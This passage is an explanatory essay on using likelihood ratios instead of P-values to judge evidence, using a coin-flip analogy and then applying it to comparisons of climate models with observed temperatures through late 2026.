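Nine heads are somewhat unusual for a fair coin, but they are evidence against the coin being fair only if another explanation makes them more probable. Comparing two explanations requires a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's principle that data support whichever hypothesis makes them more probable, and that the ratio measures how strongly.

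There are 2,042,975 ways to arrange nine heads among 25 flips. Multiplying by the probability of each arrangement gives

fair coin: 2,042,975 × 0.5²⁵ ≈ 6.1%

40% coin: 2,042,975 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6¹⁶ ≈ 15.1%

The likelihood ratio is 15.1/6.1, or about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the 40% coin. Other rivals give different ratios.

| Rival to the fair coin | Probability of nine heads | Ratio of rival to fair coin |
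|---|---|---|
| Lands heads 40% of the time | 15.1% | 2.5 |
| 36% | 16.4% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 13.4% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Any share below 50%, all equally probable | 7.0% | 1.2 |
| Any share from 0 to 100%, all equally probable | 3.8% | 0.6 |

A coin that lands heads 36% of the time gives nine heads in 25 flips the highest probability, because nine is 36% of 25. No fixed bias can therefore make that result more than 2.7 times as likely as a fair coin does. The claim that the coin could have any bias explains the result less well than the claim that it is fair, because it spreads its probability over many results that did not happen.

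The statistician Richard Royall proposed treating a likelihood ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and one above 32 as strong. Three heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by 8 to 1, and five in a row by 32 to 1. The showman's test gives a ratio well below 8. If the coin landed heads 40% of the time, the ratio would typically take about 100 flips to reach 8 and about 170 to reach 32.

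No result inside the band would have been fairly strong evidence of a loaded coin. Eight heads, the lowest count in the band, favours the best-fitting bias over a fair coin by only 5.2 to 1. In *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values*, Kager and Meester (2024) prove more generally that, unless the number of flips is very small, a P-value of 0.05 cannot correspond to a likelihood ratio above 7.5 for any bias over a fair coin.

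A tiny P-value can be almost neutral evidence. If a coin lands heads 498,172 times in a million flips, the P-value is 0.00026, meaning that a fair coin would hardly ever stray so far from half. But that exact number of heads is just as improbable if the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

This suggests judging any forecast by comparing how probable the outcome was under that forecast and under a named rival. Suppose one climate forecast predicts warming of 0.20 °C per decade, a second predicts 0.10 °C and a third predicts none. Chance variation around each prediction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 °C. Observed warming of 0.14 °C per decade would be inside all three 95% ranges. It would be 1.1 times as probable under the second forecast as under the first, but 2.2 times as probable under the first as under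 the third. Warming below the centre of a forecast can therefore be evidence for that forecast over a forecast of no warming.

### How much of the suspicion comes from the showman

A likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the flips, but a decision about the bet also needs a prior, the probability you gave each hypothesis before the test. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

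Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 40% of the time. A suspicious customer thinks there is an 80% chance that a carnival coin is loaded, or odds of 4 to 1. The test flips raise those odds to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. A trusting customer, who perhaps took the coin from her own purse, starts at 1%, and the same flips raise that to only 2.4%. Both customers treat the evidence correctly, but it brings them no closer to agreement.

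A coin that lands heads 40% of the time would still give the customer at least 40 heads about 54% of the time, so the bet would slightly favor the customer even with the loaded coin. To make money, the showman would need a more heavily loaded coin. With one that lands heads 30% of the time, the customer would win only about 2% of the time.

Nine heads in 25 tosses are 2.2 times as likely with the 30% coin as with a fair one. The suspicious customer's probability that the coin is loaded rises from 80% to 90%, and his expected loss on the bet rises from about $57 to about $76, so he should refuse it both before and after the test. The trusting customer expects to gain more than $90 both before and after. The test changes the decision only for someone who initially put the probability that the coin was loaded between 31% and 50%.

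Murphy's story is persuasive largely because it has a carnival showman in it. One of his readers objected on the blog that everyone distrusts a carnival showman, but people's trust in climate scientists varies widely. If a friend had offered the same coin with the same 25 results, most people would probably accept the bet, and they would be right to. The story shows that an outcome inside the band should not remove a well-founded suspicion, but separate evidence is needed to show that suspicion of climate models is well founded.

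### Checking the band after every flip

Murphy points to the 12th flip, when the count was outside the band. A fair coin gives two or fewer heads in 12 flips only 1.9% of the time. But nobody had decided in advance to stop at the 12th flip, which stands out only because the count was so low.

At any one flip, a fair coin has at most a 5% chance of being outside the band, but over 25 flips it has many chances to leave. Of the 33,554,432 possible sequences, 29,480,796 stay inside the band at every flip. The other 12% leave it at least once, about half of them on the low side. This percentage rises with the number of flips, and a fair coin flipped forever is certain to leave the band eventually.

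The same problem affects a chart of annual temperatures with a 95% band. A critic can point to the year when observations were furthest outside the band, and a defender can point to the year when they were closest to its centre. Either choice exaggerates the evidence unless the reader accounts for how many years there were to choose from.

Likelihood ratios are less vulnerable to this. The first 12 flips favoured the 40% coin over the fair coin by 4.0 to 1. The remaining 13 flips produced seven heads, which favoured the fair coin by 1.6 to 1 and reduced the ratio to 4.0/1.6, or 2.5.

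*On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) cites a result by the statistician Herbert Robbins that limits how often repeated checking can mislead. If a coin is fair, the chance that the likelihood ratio in favour of a particular rival hypothesis ever reaches s is at most 1/s. A dishonest researcher who kept flipping a fair coin to make it look loaded would therefore have at most a 1 in 8 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 8. The limit applies to a rival named in advance. After two heads in 12 flips, the ratio favours a coin that lands heads one-sixth of the time over a fair coin by 18 to 1, but nobody would have picked one-sixth before seeing those flips.

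Kager and Meester examined what happens when someone flips a fair coin until the count is several standard deviations from the average. This usually takes a great many flips, and the same deviation is weaker evidence when there are more of them. For a rival that treats all biases as equally probable, they derive the approximation

likelihood ratio ≈ √(π/2n) × exp(u²/2)

where n is the number of flips and u is the distance from the average in standard deviations. A count three standard deviations from the average gives a ratio of about 11 after 100 flips, but only 1.1 after 10,000.

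### Why a low count stays low

The line on the showman's chart is below the centre at all 25 flips. A fair coin has about an 8% chance of producing this. The 25 positions are not separate signs of a loaded coin, because they are not independent. If they were, and each had a 50% chance of being below the centre, the probability would be 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 33 million.

The difference arises because each point on the chart is a running total. The count after 25 flips includes the first 24, so a coin that has fallen behind tends to stay behind. A run of tails does not make later heads more likely. After 12 flips, Murphy's coin was four heads short of the expected six. A fair coin would on average stay four heads short, and in the story it did slightly better, ending up 3.5 short.

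There is an exact formula for the chance that a fair coin's count stays below half for the first 2m flips. It is half the chance of getting exactly m heads in those flips. For 24 flips,

½ × C(24, 12) / 2²⁴ = ½ × 2,704,156 / 16,777,216 ≈ 8.1%

where C(24, 12) is the number of ways to arrange 12 heads among 24 flips. A count that is below half after 24 flips is at least one whole head short, so the 25th flip cannot bring it up to half, and the chance remains 8.1%. Including counts that stay above half all the time, about one fair coin in six spends all 25 flips on the same side.

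If the coin has a constant bias, the path of the line adds no evidence beyond the final count. Kager and Meester note that the likelihood ratio is the same whether an observer knows the exact sequence of flips or only the number of heads. If all nine heads had come at the start, the line would have been above the centre for much of the test, but the evidence about the coin would have been the same.

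Each year's temperature depends partly on the years before it, because heat stored in the ocean carries over. A model with a low climate sensitivity may also run cooler than the average of its ensemble for decades. Murphy's surface chart showed only one year in one dataset reaching the models' average between 2005 and 2018. If each of those 14 years had an independent, even chance of falling below the average, the probability that all of them would be below it would be 1 in 16,384. But if the Earth behaves like one more model run, a long stretch on one side of the average is unremarkable, and 14 low years are much weaker evidence than 14 independent results.

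### From the coin to climate models

The showman's phrase "well within" comes from the climate debate. In a 2015 RealClimate blog post, *NOAA temperature record updates and the ‘hiatus’*, NASA climate modeller Gavin Schmidt wrote that current temperatures were "well within the model envelope", referring to the models of that time. By Murphy's argument, the statement was true but weak, because temperatures can be inside such an envelope even if the models warm somewhat too fast.

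Murphy's point is stronger for climate models than for coins. The band around a fair coin's count reflects only chance. Murphy likewise described the models' band as covering internal variability, but Schmidt explains that a model range also includes differences between the models, which grow with time. Disagreement between models is hardly a merit, but it makes an ensemble less likely to fail the test, because it widens the band and makes it harder for any observation to fall outside.

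*Spinning the climate model* (2013), a post on the blog of the climate scientist Judith Curry, recommends testing whether models predicted the slow warming after 1998 by comparing their trends with the observed trend, instead of checking whether temperatures are inside a broad envelope. This is closer to asking how probable the observations were under the forecast, but it still needs a specified alternative, such as a set of models with lower sensitivity. It also has the same problem as the 12th flip if someone picks 1998, an exceptionally warm El Niño year, as the starting point because of what came after it.

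Murphy's second chart, of satellite temperatures, is stronger evidence than the first. At the latest observation, two of the three satellite records were below the 95% band, so they failed even the weaker test of falling within the range. Greenland and colleagues point out that a failed test does not identify which assumption is wrong. The models may warm too fast, but the satellite records, which disagreed with one another, may also contain errors. Global temperature reached new highs in 2023 and 2024, so the charts from early 2019 are out of date.

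The coin analogy doesn't help explain why a projection missed, because a coin has only one unknown property, its bias. A climate projection depends on the forcing from many sources, including greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanoes and the sun, and on the climate's sensitivity to that forcing. A model with the right sensitivity can therefore still get the temperature wrong because its forcing was wrong.

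Suppose that a model warms by 0.5 °C for each extra watt per square metre, and that its users expect the forcing to rise by 0.6 watts per square metre over some period. They will predict

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 °C

If the world warms by only 0.20 °C, there are at least two explanations. The assumed response of 0.5 °C per watt may be right, but the forcing may have risen by only 0.4 watts per square metre (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20). Or the assumed forcing of 0.6 watts per square metre may be right, but the response may be only 0.33 °C per watt (0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.20). The temperature alone is not enough to tell which is correct. But for a further rise in forcing of 3 watts per square metre, the first implies 1.5 °C of warming and the second only 1.0 °C.

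Schmidt reported errors of the first kind immediately after the sentence about the envelope. The model runs had underestimated the cooling effect of volcanoes after 2000, and the sun had been weaker than expected. He and his colleagues estimated that correcting both errors would noticeably lower the projected temperatures. The observations would then also be well within the adjusted envelope, whichever version of the temperature record was used.

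### Corrections made after the fact

When a reader pointed out these corrections, Murphy replied that people can always look for excuses after a prediction fails. He argued that they will find errors that help their case and miss those that would hurt it, because they aren't looking for them. Another reader made the same point by extending the carnival story. After the disappointing test, the showman blames a bystander wearing a large magnet and promises to send him away before the bet, but you might still doubt the coin.

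Murphy gives an example in the third article of the Institute for Energy Research series. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen published projections that overestimated warming in their middle scenario. A 2019 review of older models by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues attributed much of the excess to Hansen's overestimates of methane and chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) emissions. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, had since restricted CFCs. Murphy cites the climate scientist Pat Michaels, who replied that Hansen's model had also exaggerated the cooling effect of sulphate aerosols by a factor of three. Correcting that as well would put the projected warming even further above what occurred.

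*The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), another post on Curry's blog, accepts that correcting a forecast of carbon dioxide concentrations would be fair if that forecast had been wrong, though it considers Hansen's quite close. But it counts the conversion of greenhouse gases into forcing as part of the model. Correcting that conversion afterwards therefore changes the model, and the corrected result no longer tests the original.

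Murphy is right to be wary of corrections that always go one way. In the second article of the Institute for Energy Research series, he similarly argues that because the cooling effect of aerosols is uncertain, modellers can adjust it until a model with high sensitivity matches past temperatures. But his reply does not show that any particular correction is wrong. If the bystander really had a magnet, and someone had measured its effect on other coins, ignoring that effect would be a mistake.

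Changing an input after a forecast misses is a correction rather than an excuse only if the new value comes from evidence other than the temperature that the model missed. Satellites measure the sun's output directly, so a modeller cannot choose its value to make the temperatures fit. The effect of small volcanic eruptions is harder to estimate, and that of aerosols is harder still. A fair correction would also update every input for which better measurements exist, even if the update makes the forecast look worse, and would settle on the method before anyone compared the result with observed temperatures.

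A fair correction for errors in the assumed forcing can show that the model's response to forcing was sound, which matters to someone estimating the effect of future emissions. The original temperature forecast was still wrong, so a city that relied on it would have planned for the wrong temperature and would need to allow for forcing errors as well next time.

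## Observed temperatures near the lower and upper edges

In 2013 the world appeared to be warming more slowly than the CMIP5 climate models had projected, but by 2025 it appeared to be warming faster than they had projected. CMIP5 is the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups run their models on shared scenarios. The groups ran these models in about 2011, using measured forcings up to 2005 and assumed ones afterwards, usually from an intermediate scenario called RCP4.5.

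Both judgements came from trends over 15 or 20 years. Short trends vary a good deal by chance, because a warm or cool year near either end tilts the line. If yearly fluctuations around a steady trend were independent, with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a trend over n years would be about

σ × √(12/n³) per year

If yearly temperatures vary independently around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the trend's standard error is 0.06 °C per decade over 15 years but only 0.008 °C per decade over 56 years. Real fluctuations persist from year to year, which makes both errors larger. A 15-year trend can therefore reach either edge of the models' range while the 56-year trend stays near the centre.

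### The slow years, 1998–2012

The IPCC's 2013 report, which RealClimate (2013) quotes, put the warming trend for 1998–2012 at 0.05 °C per decade, with a range of −0.05 to +0.15, compared with 0.12 °C per decade since 1951. *IPCC’s pause ‘logic’* (Curry, 2013) quotes the report's finding that 111 of 114 CMIP5 model runs warmed faster than observed over those 15 years. The average trend across all runs was 0.21 °C per decade.

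The comparison allowed for internal variability through the spread of the runs. The observations appeared as 100 versions of HadCRUT4, a British temperature record. According to the caption of the IPCC's *Box TS.3, Figure 1*, these differ only because of uncertainty in calculating the global average. If the real climate behaved like one more run, it would be equally likely to take any of 115 places in a ranking from slowest to fastest. The observed trend was in one of the four lowest places, and the chance of that is

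4/115 ≈ 3.5%

A 95% range leaves 2.5% beyond each end, so the observations were close to the lower edge but not clearly beyond it. The calculation is rough because several runs often came from the same model. It also doesn't account for the choice of period. People were discussing 1998–2012 because it looked unusual, and it begins with a strong El Niño, which lowers the trend.

A slightly longer period gave a similar result. In a 2013 commentary, John Fyfe, Nathan Gillett and Francis Zwiers reported that the world warmed by 0.14 ± 0.06 °C per decade from 1993 to 2012, "significantly slower" than in the CMIP5 models (quoted in Curry 2013, *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*). The models' average was 0.30 °C per decade, more than twice the observed rate. They gave three possible reasons, which could act together: errors in the assumed forcing, models that respond too strongly,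 and internal variability. PCIC (2013), a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium in Canada, adds that the same models successfully simulated the rate of warming from 1900 to 2012.

Critics of the IPCC thought the discrepancy deserved more prominence. Climate Audit's *Two Minutes to Midnight* (2013) compared observations with the projections in the IPCC's 2007 report and found them outside the projected range in every year but one since the report was published. The IPCC had changed the starting point of a similar chart between drafts, which made the observations look closer to the models. In a reply quoted by Skeptical Science, the economist Ross McKitrick said the starting value only affects where on the chart the observations and models seem to agree, and "doesn't affect the discrepancy of trends". He was right about that, since moving a line up or down does not change its slope.

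Defenders of the models objected to the choice of period. Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against mainstream climate science, noted that the world warmed almost 50% faster than the models' average over another 15-year period, 1992–2006. If the later period proved that warming had stopped, the earlier one would have proved that it was out of control. This is a fair reply to claims about a "pause", but it doesn't explain why the later trend was so low.

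### Explanations for the slow years

Warming was 0.07 °C per decade slower than the trend since 1951 and 0.16 °C per decade slower than the models' average. A factor the models already included, such as the 11-year solar cycle, might help explain the slowdown without explaining the gap between models and observations.

Part of the shortfall arose because HadCRUT4 had little data from the Arctic, which was warming faster than the rest of the world. Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way filled the gaps using satellite measurements. Skeptical Science's *Global warming since 1997 more than twice as fast as previously estimated* gives the original trend for 1997–2012 as 0.046 °C per decade. According to Carbon Brief, warming in Cowtan and Way's record was two and a half times as fast, which works out to about 0.12 °C per decade. The correction had little effect on any single year, but it steepened the trend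 because it was larger in later years.

The ocean data also contained a false cooling, because a growing share came from buoys, which give slightly cooler readings than ships. In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at the US agency NOAA corrected for this and made several other improvements, which raised their warming trend for 1998–2012 from about 0.04 to 0.09 °C per decade. The two corrections apply to different records, so they can't simply be added together.

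The models and observations also use slightly different measures of temperature. The models' figures are for air temperature everywhere, whereas observations combine air temperature over land with water temperature at sea, which rises more slowly. RealClimate estimates that by 2022 this made a difference of about 0.05 °C, and that errors in the assumed forcing, such as underestimated volcanic cooling, made a difference of about 0.1 °C.

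The remaining explanation is internal variability. The IPCC attributed roughly half of the slowdown to it and half to weaker growth in forcing, or about 0.035 °C per decade each, and acknowledged that most simulations had not reproduced the slowdown. Marotzke and Forster later compared simulated and observed trends for every 15-year period from 1900 to 2012. They concluded that internal variability dominated the differences over periods this short, and found no sign that the models' differing sensitivities mattered.

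Scientists continued to disagree about how to describe the period. *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues, 2016) rejected the claim that the slowdown lacked a sound scientific basis. Other researchers found that the change in the warming rate was never statistically significant. The two positions are compatible, because a slowdown can have identifiable causes, such as a run of cool years in the Pacific, and still be too small to distinguish from chance in a short record.

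The years of slow warming were weak evidence that the models were too sensitive. Faulty measurements and forcing errors explained part of the gap between modeled and observed warming, and internal variability could explain much of the rest. But the observations could not rule out that the models warmed somewhat too fast.

### From the lower edge to the upper one

In December 2025 Zeke Hausfather published a comparison that also appeared as Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Between 2011 and 2025 the world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade. This trend was further above the CMIP5 average than the 1998–2012 trend was below it.

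To avoid cherry-picking a starting year, Hausfather then calculated the trend to 2025 from every starting year between 1970 and 2011. He did this for three generations of models and for a version of the newest that excludes the "hot models". Each range covers the middle 90% of runs.

| Models, and when they ran | Trend since 1970 | Trends from later starting years |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, about 2004 | Close to observations | Too slow; observations leave the range for starting years from 2002–2004 |
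| CMIP5, about 2011 | About 10% too fast; observations well inside the range | Too slow; observations above the range for the past 18 years |
| CMIP6, about 2020 | About 23% too fast; observations on the low side of the range | Close to observations from the mid-2000s, then slightly too slow |
| CMIP6, screened | Similar to CMIP5 | Observations inside the range |

The same temperature record can therefore make CMIP6 look too hot or CMIP5 look too cool, depending on the starting year. The long trend is the better test of how strongly the models respond to forcing, because chance has much less effect on it. But if warming sped up ten years ago, a trend since 1970 would hardly show it yet.

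The slow and fast trends are also not independent evidence. The slow trend ends in 2012 and the fast one begins in 2011, when a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, lowered global temperatures. Cool years around 2011 pull down the end of the first trend line and the start of the second, making the earlier warming look slower and the later warming look faster.

Temperatures don't have to leave the models' range for this to happen. Suppose the models warm steadily by 0.20 °C per decade, and the real world is 0.15 °C below their average in 2011 and 0.15 °C above it in 2025. An ordinary El Niño or La Niña can cause departures of that size. Over those 14 years the world gains 0.30 °C on the models, which is 0.21 °C per decade, so its own trend is about

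0.20 + 0.21 = 0.41 °C per decade

A chart of temperatures would show the world within the range throughout, while a chart of 15-year trends could show it above the range.

Hausfather thinks internal variability probably caused part of the warming of 0.4 °C per decade, since the period began with La Niña and ended soon after the El Niño of 2023–24. He cites an estimate of 0.27 °C per decade for the human-caused part. That rate would fit the screened CMIP6 models better than it fits the full set, and is well above the 0.2 °C per decade typical of the years since 1970. He urges caution in drawing conclusions from the recent trend because the 1998–2012 slowdown largely vanished in later years.

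The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range for global temperature in 2016–2035 of 0.3 to 0.7 °C above the 1986–2005 average. The IPCC set this range lower than the models' own range, partly because the models had recently shown more warming than was observed. Climate Lab Book, the blog of the climate scientist Ed Hawkins, shows that observations for 2016–2021 were in the warm part of the likely range.

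### Two estimates for the heat of 2023 and 2024

Record temperatures in 2023 and 2024 led some scientists to suspect that the models were leaving something out. Two later studies calculated how improbable the heat was. One found odds of once in 512 years, and the other found a chance of about 12% in a single year, or once in eight years. The results differ so much mainly because the studies calculated the odds of different events.

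Terhaar, Burger and colleagues, in *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* (2025), studied the ocean surface between 60° south and 60° north. From April 2023 to March 2024, this area was 0.25 °C warmer than in the previous record year, 2015–16. Earlier records were set by much smaller margins, 0.16 °C in 2015–16 and 0.14 °C in 1997–98. The researchers therefore asked how often a new record would beat the old one by at least 0.25 °C.

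The ocean record is too short to answer this directly, so Terhaar and colleagues generated 100 million years of artificial temperatures. They added random fluctuations to the current warming trend, using a simple noise model called AR(1):

this year's departure from the trend = φ × last year's departure + a new random shock

The number φ determines how much of a warm or cool year carries over into the next. Jumps of at least 0.25 °C occurred once in 512 years on average, with a 95% range of 205 to 1,185 years, and never occurred without a warming trend. They were similarly rare in climate models. Across 270 simulations covering 2000 to 2040, a total of 11,070 model years, 11 such jumps occurred, or one in 1,006 years.

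A once-in-512-years event is more likely to occur over a longer period. The chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − (511/512)²⁵, or about 5%. The likelihood also depends heavily on the size of the margin, since the models produced jumps above 0.2 °C six to seven times as often as jumps above 0.25 °C.

Mann and colleagues instead estimated how likely it was that the 2024 average temperature of the whole surface, land included, would be at least as high as observed. They used their scaled average of the CMIP6 models as the expected temperature and treated the differences between observations and this curve as a sample of internal variability. They fitted a noise model to the differences, generated 40,000 alternative histories and counted how many were warmer than the observed 2024. Across six combinations of temperature records and model sets, the share ranged from 4.2% to 19% and averaged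 12%.

A very high temperature is more common than a very large jump in the record. If the trend rises by 0.02 °C a year and the old record is eight years old, the trend accounts for 0.16 °C. To beat the old record by 0.25 °C, the new year must be 0.09 °C further above the trend than the old record year was. That condition is hard to meet because record years are usually well above the trend already. The years in between must also not have raised the record much. The temperature in 2024 could therefore be fairly ordinary for its date even though the jump in 2023–24 was extraordinary.

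Mann and colleagues also criticised how Terhaar and colleagues estimated the noise. Terhaar and colleagues had removed all variations slower than 40 years before measuring it, but this step cannot cleanly separate internal variability from the response to forcing, because both contain fast and slow parts. The type of noise model seems to matter less. Mann and colleagues' main calculation used ARMA(1,2), in which the shocks of the two previous years also directly affect the current year. When they used AR(1) instead, the average for 2024 was still about 11%.

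Neither study found that the heat contradicted the models. Mann and colleagues had scaled the modelled warming to match past observations, so their result supports the models less than it may appear to, though the scaling was small. The result supports the shape of the modelled warming and the estimated size of natural fluctuations, but does not independently test how strongly the models respond to forcing.

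### How unequal "consistent" years can be

The same method gives a probability for every record year since 1998. The table shows the chance of a temperature at least as high as the observed one, given human-caused warming.

| Record year | Average of six calculations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2.5% | 1.5–4.1% |
| 2005 | 30% | 26–33% |
| 2010 | 40% | 29–51% |
| 2014 | 69% | 62–75% |
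| 2015 | 29% | 18–42% |
| 2016 | 13% | 8–17% |
| 2023 | 24% | 18–32% |
| 2024 | 12% | 4–19% |

If a year is exactly as warm as expected for its date, there was a 50% chance that it would have been warmer. The year 2014 was slightly cool for its date but still set a record for warmth, because the trend had risen so far by then.

On a bell curve, the 1998 temperature was 1.96 standard deviations above the expected value, almost exactly on the upper edge of a 95% range. The 2024 temperature was about 1.2 standard deviations above and the 2014 temperature about 0.5 below. The probability density is 15% of its central value at the 1998 point, 49% at the 2024 point and 89% at the 2014 point. Relative to expectations, a temperature like that of 2014 was therefore about six times as probable as one like that of 1998, and one like that of 2024 was more than three times as probable.

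Whether 1998 counts as "consistent" depends on the temperature record. It falls just inside the 95% range in both calculations that use NASA's record and just outside it in the four that use the other two records. This difference matters little, because one such year is unremarkable in a long record. If years were independent, the chance of at least one year above the upper edge of its 95% range between 1998 and 2024 would be 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%.

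### Has warming accelerated?

A single hot year is weak evidence of how fast the climate is warming. In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf reported in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* that warming had sped up since about 2015. In the raw temperatures up to 2024, the change in the warming rate was not significant at the 95% level. After they removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation, the change was significant with more than 98% confidence in all five records they used.

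To do this, they first drew a smooth curve through the temperatures. They then estimated how strongly departures from the curve followed sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific, volcanic particles in the air and the number of sunspots, each with its own time lag. They subtracted these effects to get an adjusted record with less noise, and repeated the procedure until the results hardly changed.

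Foster and Rahmstorf tested the adjusted temperature records against a constant rate of warming in two ways. One used a curve whose slope changes steadily, and gave a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, depending on the record. The other used two straight lines that meet at the year of best fit, 2013 or 2014, and gave 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade. They point out that the two descriptions cannot both be right. Rejecting a constant rate does not show which alternative is correct, so the evidence that warming accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much it accelerated.

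The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen replied on RealClimate two days later with *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026). He calls the methods generally sound but notes that the tests treat the adjustments as exact. Nobody knows exactly how much El Niño warmed 2023 and 2024, and any error in removing its effect remains in the adjusted record. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge this limitation. When they left out those two years, the two-line test still reached 95% confidence in the NASA and NOAA records, but not in the other three.

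Lenssen also checked whether warming sped up in the models. In the screened CMIP6 models, the average trend rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, and the observations fell within the models' 95% range. Faster warming is therefore consistent with these models, and would be evidence against them only if it were much faster than they simulated. Individual runs vary too much for 13 years of data to show such a difference clearly.

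The headlines focused on the prediction that warming would pass 1.5 °C by 2030. Foster replied under Lenssen's article that the prediction was conditional on warming continuing at the pace of the last decade.

By October, another year of data had brought the raw record close to the 0.05 threshold. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, repeated the two-line test with temperatures up to 2025 and obtained a P-value of 0.06 for the average of six records and values from 0.02 to 0.13 for the individual records. Someone who treats 0.05 as a strict limit would conclude that NOAA's record shows an acceleration and the Japanese one does not, although both estimate the same global temperature.

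Hausfather mainly criticized a paper by Jin and Pu, which reported a significant doubling of the warming rate in the raw data. Jin and Pu tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015, chose the one with the greatest contrast, and then tested it as though they had picked it in advance. They also fitted two separate lines, and the second was steeper because it began 0.11 °C below the end of the first. Joining the lines at 2010 reduced the recent rate from 0.41 to 0.32 °C per decade.

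To measure the effect of these choices, Hausfather generated 5,000 artificial records that warmed at a steady 0.20 °C per decade. A sound test should detect an acceleration in at most 5% of them, but the method he was criticising did so in 22% to 34%. A decade earlier, Rahmstorf, Foster and a co-author had pointed out the same two mistakes in papers that claimed a significant slowdown.

### Stronger forcing or a more sensitive climate

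Even if the acceleration is real, it does not show that the climate is more sensitive than scientists thought. Forcing has grown faster too, mainly because cleaner air contains fewer cooling aerosols. Foster and Rahmstorf cite estimates that it rose by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 in 2010–2019. If the planet warms by 0.5 °C for each extra watt per square metre, the expected rate of warming rises from

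0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 °C per decade

This is close to the 0.27 °C that Hausfather cites for human-caused warming, and it requires no increase in sensitivity. But the effect of aerosols is uncertain, so a smaller rise in forcing combined with a stronger response could produce the same rate.

The 2020 limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, a much-discussed cause, probably explains little of the change in global temperature. Mann and colleagues cite an estimate that the limit had added less than 0.03 °C by 2024.

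James Hansen, who made the 1988 projections, argues in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (2026) that climate sensitivity is significantly higher than 3 °C. He presents the temperatures of late 2026 as a contest between his forecast and Hausfather's. A record year would be poor evidence for either view of sensitivity, because a very strong El Niño makes a record likely under both.

### November 2026

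In most forecasts, the 2026 El Niño is the strongest on record. In early November, Hausfather (2026) projected in *State of the climate* that the year would average about 1.52 °C above pre-industrial levels across six temperature datasets, with a 67% chance of being warmer than 2024. That chance varied widely between datasets, from 97% in Berkeley Earth's to less than 20% in ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by combining observations with a weather model. For 2027, he projected about 1.7 °C and a 96% chance of a record high.

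Hausfather (2026) reported on 2 December, in *The first month above 2C*, that November 2026 was 2.05 °C above the 1850–1900 average in ERA5. It was the first of 1,043 months since 1940 to reach 2 °C, and it beat the previous record by 0.27 °C. By the start of December, 2026 and 2024 were almost level in ERA5, at about 1.6 °C.

These figures compare each month with the same month in the nineteenth century. By absolute temperature, the hottest months are still July 2023 and August 2026. August averaged 16.96 °C but was only 1.65 °C above pre-industrial levels, according to Scientific American (2026).

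The 2 °C figure is also uncertain. Other groups had not yet published their November temperatures, and some may show the month below 2 °C. Temperature records have recently differed by as much as 0.1 °C, twice the margin by which ERA5 exceeded 2 °C.

Most of November's warmth came from the long-term trend, which Hausfather puts at 1.48 °C in ERA5. The months at the peak of earlier very strong El Niños were 0.35 to 0.45 °C above the trend of their time. The February 2016 peak, 0.45 °C above the trend, would today produce a month at

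1.48 + 0.45 ≈ 1.9 °C

November 2026 was nearly 0.6 °C above the trend, as one might expect with a stronger El Niño.

The month's temperature is well above the IPCC's very likely range for 2021–2040, 1.2 to 1.8 °C, but that range applies to a 20-year average. Hausfather estimates that the long-term average is now between 1.4 and 1.5 °C. So far, the first month above a given level has come 10 to 21 years before the long-term average reached that level. For example, the first month above 1 °C was March 1990, and the 20-year average reached 1 °C in 2011. Hausfather expects the average to reach 2 °C between 2043 and 2047 if warming continues at recent rates.

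A rough extrapolation puts the 2021–2040 average at about 1.6 °C. The middle of the period is about four years away, and the trend would rise from 1.48 °C to about 1.6 °C by then at either the average rate of the past 30 years (0.28 °C per decade) or the faster current rate in Hausfather's fit (0.34 °C per decade). An average of 1.6 °C would be 0.1 °C above the IPCC's central estimate and, on a bell curve, 86% as likely as that estimate. A month 0.25 °C above the upper edge of the range can therefore occur in a period whose average is close to the middle.

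The rate of warming affects temperatures at the end of the century much more than one hot month does. Extending the trend in a straight line to the middle of 2081–2100 gives about 2.8 °C of warming at 0.20 °C per decade, 3.3 °C at 0.28 and 3.7 °C at 0.34. The first is close to the IPCC's central estimate of 2.7 °C for SSP2-4.5, the second is near the upper edge of 3.5 °C, and the third is above it. The straight lines probably overstate the warming, because emissions in that scenario fall in the second half of the century, which would slow it. Even so, a lasting change of 0.1 °C per decade in the rate would change the result by more than 0.6 °C, while one hot month changes a 20-year average by less than 0.01 °C.

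## How people picture a range

Climate reports usually give a central estimate and two edges, so readers have to imagine how likely the values in between are. Psychologists have tested what readers imagine, using projections of warming or sea level as well as forecasts on other subjects, such as rainfall. Results from other subjects may not apply fully to climate change, because many people already have strong opinions about it.

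### The shape readers imagine

People who see the same range imagine very different distributions, as Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory found in *At Home on the Range* (2015). According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, most participants who saw only a numerical range imagined either a bell curve or a flat distribution, in which every value is equally likely. Some imagined a U shape, with the edges more likely than the middle.

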